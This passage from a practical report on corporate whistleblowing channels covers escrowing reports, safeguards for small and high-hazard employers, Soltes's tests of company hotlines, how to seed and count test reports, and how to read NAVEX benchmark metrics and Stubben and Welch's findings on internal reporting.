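Encryption stops protecting the report once the recipient opens it. A busy director may paste three pages into a chatbot and read only the summary, which discloses the report to the chatbot's supplier and loses the benefit of receiving the original. EthicsPortal's contract prohibits sending report content to any AI model, but it can't bind a customer's director. The employer needs its own rule that recipients write their acknowledgement from the original and use only approved tools afterwards. Opening reports on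 a device without internet access would help enforce this rule but would be less convenient.

### Holding a report until someone else names the same person

All the safeguards so far are meant to deliver a report quickly, but some reporters would prefer to delay theirs. An employee whose manager has harassed her may expect that nobody will believe the first person to complain. Ayres and Unkovic call this the first-mover disadvantage in *Information Escrows* (2012). They propose that she give her complaint to a trusted intermediary, the escrow agent, who would pass it on only if at least one other person accuses the same manager.

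Holding a complaint until a second one arrives suits harms that one person repeats against several victims, each of whom has only their own word as evidence. The second complaint makes the first more credible, and neither victim has to come forward alone. Waiting also does less harm if the victim would otherwise never report.

Ayres and Unkovic include corporate whistleblowing among the possible uses, but escrow is a bad fit for an urgent danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that a second technician reports the valves (an invented figure). The buses would stay on the road for an average of ten months before Marta's report was released, and there would be about a 53% chance (0.9^6) that it was still in escrow after six months. A second report would also add little, because an engineer can test a valve without knowing how many people complained about it.

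The matching rule can also miss related reports. Marta blames the quality manager at her plant, while a technician at another plant would blame the one there, even if both managers were following the same order from above. An agent who matches reports by name would release neither report. An accused manager could exploit the rule by submitting a false complaint about himself to find out whether anyone else had complained.

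A reporter whose complaint is held in escrow may believe she has warned the company when nobody there knows about it, which could also leave her without legal protection. An employer that offers escrow should therefore first ask whether anyone could be badly hurt, and send any report where the answer is yes straight to the recipients. For other reports, the escrow agent should contact the reporter after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and ask whether she wants to release the complaint, keep waiting or withdraw it.

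### A small employer and a high-hazard operator

At Wells Fargo, Boeing and the FDA, warnings failed because people ignored, mislabelled or misplaced them, not because someone broke into a server. An employer with little money should therefore name a second recipient and arrange cover for absences before it buys encryption.

A company with 60 employees would receive about two reports a year at the rate in NAVEX's benchmark, so it hardly needs software. A company that makes brakes, runs a chemical plant or operates aircraft has more reports to keep track of and more people who might want to interfere with them.

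| Safeguard | Minimum for a small employer | Fuller set for a high-hazard operator |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Recipients read the reporter's own letter, e-mail or form | The system locks the original and shows it before any summary |
| Recipients | The owner and an outside lawyer, whom staff can also contact alone | An independent director and an outside engineer, each with a deputy |
| Acknowledgement | A signed reply within two working days that quotes a detail | The same within 24 hours |
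| Absence | Each recipient names a deputy before going on leave | A 24-hour timer that nobody can reset sends the original to the deputy |
| Closure | A written reason, with a copy to the other recipient | The same, and either recipient can reopen the case |
| Human contact | A phone number and the offer of a meeting away from work | A line that a person answers at all hours and who can reach someone able to stop work |
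| Encryption | Optional, but recipients use mailboxes that the company's IT staff can't open | End to end if a suitable product offers it, and otherwise to recipients' keys without an administrator's escrow key |
| Receipt | A dated letter | A signed receipt for reporters who want one |
| Log | A numbered list that the lawyer keeps | A chained log, with a daily fingerprint sent outside the company |

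If the lawyer charges $500 an hour and spends two hours on each report (invented figures), the small employer pays about $2,000 a year. The high-hazard operator's largest expense is probably staffing the telephone, since answering one line for all 8,760 hours of the year takes about five full-time employees. If the operator's control room is already staffed at night, the people there could take urgent calls, as long as callers can also reach someone who doesn't work for the plant manager.

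## Testing whether reports get through

Even if a company adopts all of these safeguards, the telephone number in its code of conduct may not work, so someone has to test the channel. Soltes (2020) tested the hotlines of nearly 250 American companies in *Paper Versus Practice*, and a company can use much of his method to test its own hotline.

### What happened when an outsider tried the hotlines

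Soltes, of Harvard Business School, randomly selected 250 companies from the S&P 500 and S&P 400 indexes of large and medium-sized listed companies. In the summer and autumn of 2017 he sent them up to four messages each. In one, the writer asked whether a city councillor could use the company's car park for a school event, given that the council also decides on zoning. In another, a supervisor had told the writer to hold back invoices until the next quarter. The other two concerned a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally and an employee who was missing out on clients because he did not drink. An earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), includes the texts of the messages.

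Soltes asked compliance officers from outside the sample to check his drafts. They found the first drafts too precise and well formatted to pass for real reports, so he made them more casual. He sent the messages through web forms, or by e-mail if there was no form, in random order over two months. He had also planned to phone them in, but in trials the text that reached the company depended too much on who typed it. His calls to one line were cut off twice, after 11 and 13 minutes. In the end he called the phone lines only to check that someone would take a report.

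He found at least one obstacle at 49 companies, or 20% of the sample. He could not test another 19, in some cases because the contact details were behind a staff login. Of the 53 obstacles, 43 were on websites, five involved e-mail and five involved telephones:

- Twenty links led to a hotline vendor's general website. Anyone who rang the vendor for help was told to go back to their own company for the right address.
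- Thirteen web forms did not work properly, for example because they required a location but did not list the company's real ones.
- Four e-mail addresses bounced. A fifth, advertised as anonymous, accepted messages only from company accounts.
- Two phone lines were dead. At another company, the employee who answered said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an "anonymous" report.

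Soltes suggests that many of these hotlines once worked but failed later without anyone noticing. A company should therefore retest every published link and number whenever it changes its website or vendor.

Companies answered most of the messages that reached them. Of the 638 that Soltes analysed, they closed or ignored 64 (10%) without replying within two weeks. The average response time was 4.7 days. He reasonably concluded that claims of companies routinely ignoring their hotlines are exaggerated.

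But a reply shows only that somebody dealt with the message, and some of the replies were worrying. Forty-six companies answered the car park question without asking for more facts, and split almost evenly between yes and no. Two companies referred the invoice question, which could have been about accounting fraud, to human resources. Soltes also estimated that replies signed by a named person had an 18% chance of treating the invoices as serious, compared with 4% for other replies. Companies that sign their replies may simply be more careful, but the result fits the case for acknowledgements from a named person.

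The study predates most automated intake, and Soltes expected large companies to have better hotlines than small ones. He also couldn't see who inside a company read his messages.

### How to seed a report

A company that tests its own channel can follow a report to the person who should read it. The steps below adapt Soltes's method to a test report that the company submits itself.

1. An independent director approves the test, and someone outside the compliance department runs it. Only those two and a lawyer know the texts and dates. The lawyer keeps a copy of each text from before the test, so that nobody can later dismiss a real complaint as a seeded one.
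2. People who know the work write the texts. They vary the language, subject, length, route and time of day, and how openly each text states the danger. Some should mention it only in the last line.
3. The texts accuse no real person and no job that only one person holds. They can refer to a batch number that does not exist, so that nobody falls under suspicion.
4. The tester records when the system created a record, when a person first opened it, when someone with power to act read the original, and when that person acknowledged it.
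5. The tester compares the text at each step with the original.
6. The tester reveals the test as soon as a person with power to act has acknowledged the report, or when the deadline passes. This should happen before anyone interviews staff or stops a production line.
7. The company leaves seeded reports out of its hotline statistics.

For the fifth step, the tester can list the facts in the text beforehand. A seeded version of Marta's complaint might contain five: the valves leak, the leak starts below minus ten, staff warm the valves before the test, a manager told them to, and the valves go into buses. "Employee disagrees with valve test procedure" keeps none of them. The tester can then count the facts to find out whether the intake record, the summary or the translation lost them.

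Soltes had to worry about wasting other companies' money and legal liability for misrepresentation. He wrote his messages as questions about conduct that might still happen, included words like "suppose", and agreed not to name the companies. A company testing itself can word some of its test messages this way, but not all, because intake staff may treat a question as less urgent than an allegation. The EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information, so the tester should have legal advice and written permission. Nobody should send a test report to a regulator that has not agreed to it, since a false alarm could take an inspector away from a real danger.

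Once staff know that tests happen, a handler may mistake a real report for a test. Handlers should therefore treat every report as real until the tester says otherwise. It is still better to tell employees in general terms that the company tests the channel, because they might trust it less if they found out by accident.

### How many seeded reports are enough

If intake drops 10% of a certain type of report, each seeded report of that type has a 90% chance of getting through. The chance that 29 independent ones all get through is 0.9^29, or about 5%, so a tester who sends that many has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one dropped. Lower drop rates take many more reports to detect.

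| Share of reports that intake drops | Seeded reports needed for a 95% chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Even if all 29 test reports get through, intake could still be dropping some reports. With a 5% drop rate, all 29 would get through 23% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the reports are independent. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so sending 29 copies of one text tests little more than sending one. Similarly, 29 reports in English don't test how intake handles Polish. Testing six types of report would take 174 seeded reports a year. Handlers would probably notice them, and reading them at 15 minutes each would take over 43 hours. The company can instead run several hundred invented texts through a separate copy of the intake software, which takes no handler time, and save the live tests for the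 steps that people carry out. It should repeat both kinds of test after any change to the software or its instructions.

If one of the 29 test reports goes missing, the true share of reports that go missing could be anything from about 0.1% to 18%, so there is little point in estimating it. The tester should find out where the test report stopped and check the same day whether any real reports stopped there too.

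A company with 60 employees can't hide 29 seeded reports among the one or two real ones it gets each year. Instead, it can call the number and write to the address twice a year, then confirm that both recipients received the message.

### Rereading closed reports

Seeded reports can only test for problems that somebody thought of, but rereading a random selection of closed reports can reveal others. The person rereading them should come from outside the team that handled them, and should decide whether each original report describes a serious danger before seeing its label, summary or outcome.

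In the invented example of a company with 2,000 reports a year, the classifier did not flag 1,586 of them. Suppose the reader checks 300 of these at random and finds no missed reports. If 1% of the unflagged reports were missed reports, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The true share could therefore be about 1%, or about 16 reports. Adjusting for the sample being nearly a fifth of the unflagged reports lowers this only to about 14.

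That pool contains two serious reports. The table shows how likely a reader who spends 15 minutes on each report is to come across at least one of them.

| Reports read | Hours | Chance of including at least one of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 34% |
| 1,230 | 308 | 95% |
| 1,586 | 397 | 100% |

When serious reports are this rare, a sample large enough to find one has to include most of the reports. With another 89 hours, the company could read every report and find both serious ones. Reading each report when it arrives would be even better, because rereading them later may uncover a brake defect only after months of winter driving.

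Sampling works much better for common errors. If one summary in ten leaves out the main danger, a reader who compares 50 summaries with their originals will find about five such omissions, enough to show that the summaries need fixing.

A company that can't read every report should start with those most likely to have been mishandled. In 2025, handlers closed between 15% and 25% of the reports in each broad category within a day, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). Some of those reports would have been simple, but NAVEX warns that others remain under investigation in another department after they are marked closed in the system. A reviewer could read every report closed on the first day or without contacting the reporter, plus a random sample of the rest.

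### Routine measures that inform or mislead

Between tests, directors have to rely on routine figures. They can compare these with NAVEX's benchmark, which covers reports that 4,052 of the vendor's customers received in 2025. The table shows medians across these organisations.

| Measure | NAVEX median | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | A site that has gone quiet | It rises when a company starts recording conversations with managers |
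| Time until a person reads the report | Not published | Whether a warning can arrive in time | The system may count opening a file as reading it |
| Substantiation rate | 44% | Types of report that investigators rarely confirm | It rises if handlers close vague reports as "insufficient information" |
| Time to closure | 28 days | A growing backlog | Closing a report without investigating it is quickest of all |
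| Share of reporters told the outcome | Not published | Whether reporters get a chance to object | The company may count messages that nobody opened |

The two measures that NAVEX does not publish are the most useful for judging whether reports get through, and a company can calculate both from its own records. It should give the longest wait as well as the median, because one report can wait six weeks even when the median is four hours. It should also count a reporter as informed only if they opened the message. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing, so most would have missed any question or answer left there.

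Report volume depends heavily on what a company counts. NAVEX customers that recorded reports from all sources had a median of 2.36 per 100 employees, while those that recorded only web and hotline reports had 1.06. The rise in Boeing's Speak Up reports is hard to interpret for the same reason. Volume also varies widely between organisations, with the middle 80% ranging from 0.3 to 13.6 reports per 100 employees. Dividing all the reports by all the employees gives about three per 100, well above the median of 1.65, because a few organisations have very high volumes.

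The substantiation rate is a poor measure of whether a channel catches serious dangers. The median rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. Anonymous reports may be weaker or harder to check, or investigators may try less hard on them. Across all organisations, the rate for retaliation complaints was 16%, which might mean that most were unfounded or that retaliation is hard to prove. A high rate can also mislead. The investigator who found one leaking batch at Marta's company would have counted her complaint as substantiated without discovering why the valves passed the test.

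Directors should also ask what action followed substantiated reports, because faster intake won't help if the organisation does nothing once investigators confirm a report. Organisations took no action in 13.7% of substantiated cases overall, and in 35.9% at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees.

NAVEX's figures come from its own customers, who chose to buy a reporting system and who enter the labels and closing dates themselves. The benchmark also leaves out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so the median volume is probably too high for employers in general. About 82% of the reports came from North America. In 2025 NAVEX said that organisations headquartered there received more than twice the volume of those in Europe, where the 2024 figure was 0.67 reports per 100 employees. A German company with one report per 100 employees would therefore be below the global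 median but above the European figure.

Safecall (2026) received 71% of its reports online, compared with 34% for NAVEX, whose customers also log conversations, letters and e-mails. Two companies whose employees report concerns in the same way could have online shares this far apart just because they record different kinds of reports.

### Why a low count is not good news

Some executives treat the number of reports as the number of problems and want it to be zero. Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch heard this goal from many of the compliance officers they spoke to. In an article for NAVEX, they point out that a company can easily get to zero reports by not telling employees about the hotline or by making them uncomfortable using it. They cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

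In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) tested whether companies with more internal reports get into more trouble. They analysed nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed US companies. They compared how actively each company used its system, measured partly by the number of reports, with what happened to the company later.

The available effect sizes come from a 2018 version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. The researchers summarised it in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one.

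| Period after the reports | Material lawsuits pending | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% less |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% less |

The published version also found that companies with more reports received fewer and smaller government fines, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. The 2018 version found no sign that active internal systems led to more reports to regulators.

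This is good evidence that having many reports doesn't mean a company is badly run, but it does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Companies with active systems were also older and more profitable, and among larger companies, those with active systems tended to have stronger corporate governance. Honest, competent managers could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits, even if nobody learned anything from the reports.

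Stubben and Welch's partial answer is that if serious problems drove both reports and lawsuits, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits, but they had fewer. That makes it more plausible that managers used the reports to deal with problems early, but good management could still have caused both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits. According to the published article, NAVEX supplied the reports. It also benefits from the finding, although that alone is no reason to think the finding wrong.

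The researchers overstate the case in their blog post when they write that more reports indicate an effort by management to get ahead of problems. At Wells Fargo, allegations kept rising while managers left the cause in place. A director can't tell from an average across a thousand companies whether their own managers are fixing problems or doing what Wells Fargo's did.

The number of recorded reports depends on how many problems there are, how many of them employees report, and how many of those reports the company records. Suppose one plant has 100 hazards and employees report 10% of them, while another has 25 and employees report 80%. If the company records every report, the first plant has 10 and the second has 20. An executive who rewards low counts would reward the first plant, which has four times as many hazards, and would give its manager a reason to keep employees quiet.

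A year with no reports can be informative if the site is large enough. At the median rate, a plant with 400 employees would receive between six and seven reports a year. If reports arrived independently, the plant would have a year with none by chance about once in 700 years. But at 0.3 reports per 100 employees, near the bottom of NAVEX's range, this would happen in 30% of years. The company should therefore compare the plant with its own past and with similar plants before drawing conclusions. In a firm of 60 people, a year with no reports means very little because it is normal.

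### Signs that a channel has failed

The clearest sign that reports aren't getting through is a warning that surfaces only after the harm. After an accident, recall or lawsuit, someone should search for earlier reports about the same problem, including those that went to managers, and find out where each one stopped. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, who did this after discovering a theft scheme. He found more than seven hotline calls about it from the previous two years. The scheme had cost over $100,000, and he thought properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. Before 2014, he wrote, nobody had adequately investigated the 100 or more fraud allegations that reached the hotline each year.

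Other signs can appear before anyone gets hurt:

- A seeded report passes its deadline without an acknowledgement from a named person.
- A regulator or journalist asks about a complaint that the company cannot find in its records.
- Several people report the same problem, and handlers close each report separately.
- Reports from one site or in one language stop after a change of manager, vendor or software.
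- Reporters write back to say that the company has misunderstood them, and nobody corrects the record.

One of these is enough reason to investigate, but not to conclude that someone suppressed a report. A translation setting, for example, can accidentally block every report in one language.

### Who should receive the results

The tester should send the results to the audit committee and the head of compliance at the same time. The head of compliance needs them to repair the fault, but should not be able to change the wording before the committee sees it, as an executive at Wells Fargo tried to do. The directors should receive each failed report in full, next to whatever reached the intended reader, because a summary such as "27 of 29 delivered" would leave out what happened to the other two.

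If a director caused the failure, for example by leaving a seeded report unread, the tester should tell the other directors and the committee's outside lawyer. The vendor should learn about faults in its software but should not see test reports the company hasn't used yet, since the vendor could adjust the software to recognise them.

A real missed report found during a test should go to its two recipients the same day, without waiting for the tester's findings or the next committee meeting.

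Employees should also get a short account of how many reports were seeded, how many reached a person able to act, the longest delay and what the company repaired, so that someone like Marta can judge the channel before she uses it. Prosecutors may also want the results, because American prosecutors and courts can treat a company more leniently if it had an effective compliance programme when the misconduct occurred. Soltes suggests that the FBI could test the hotline by calling it.
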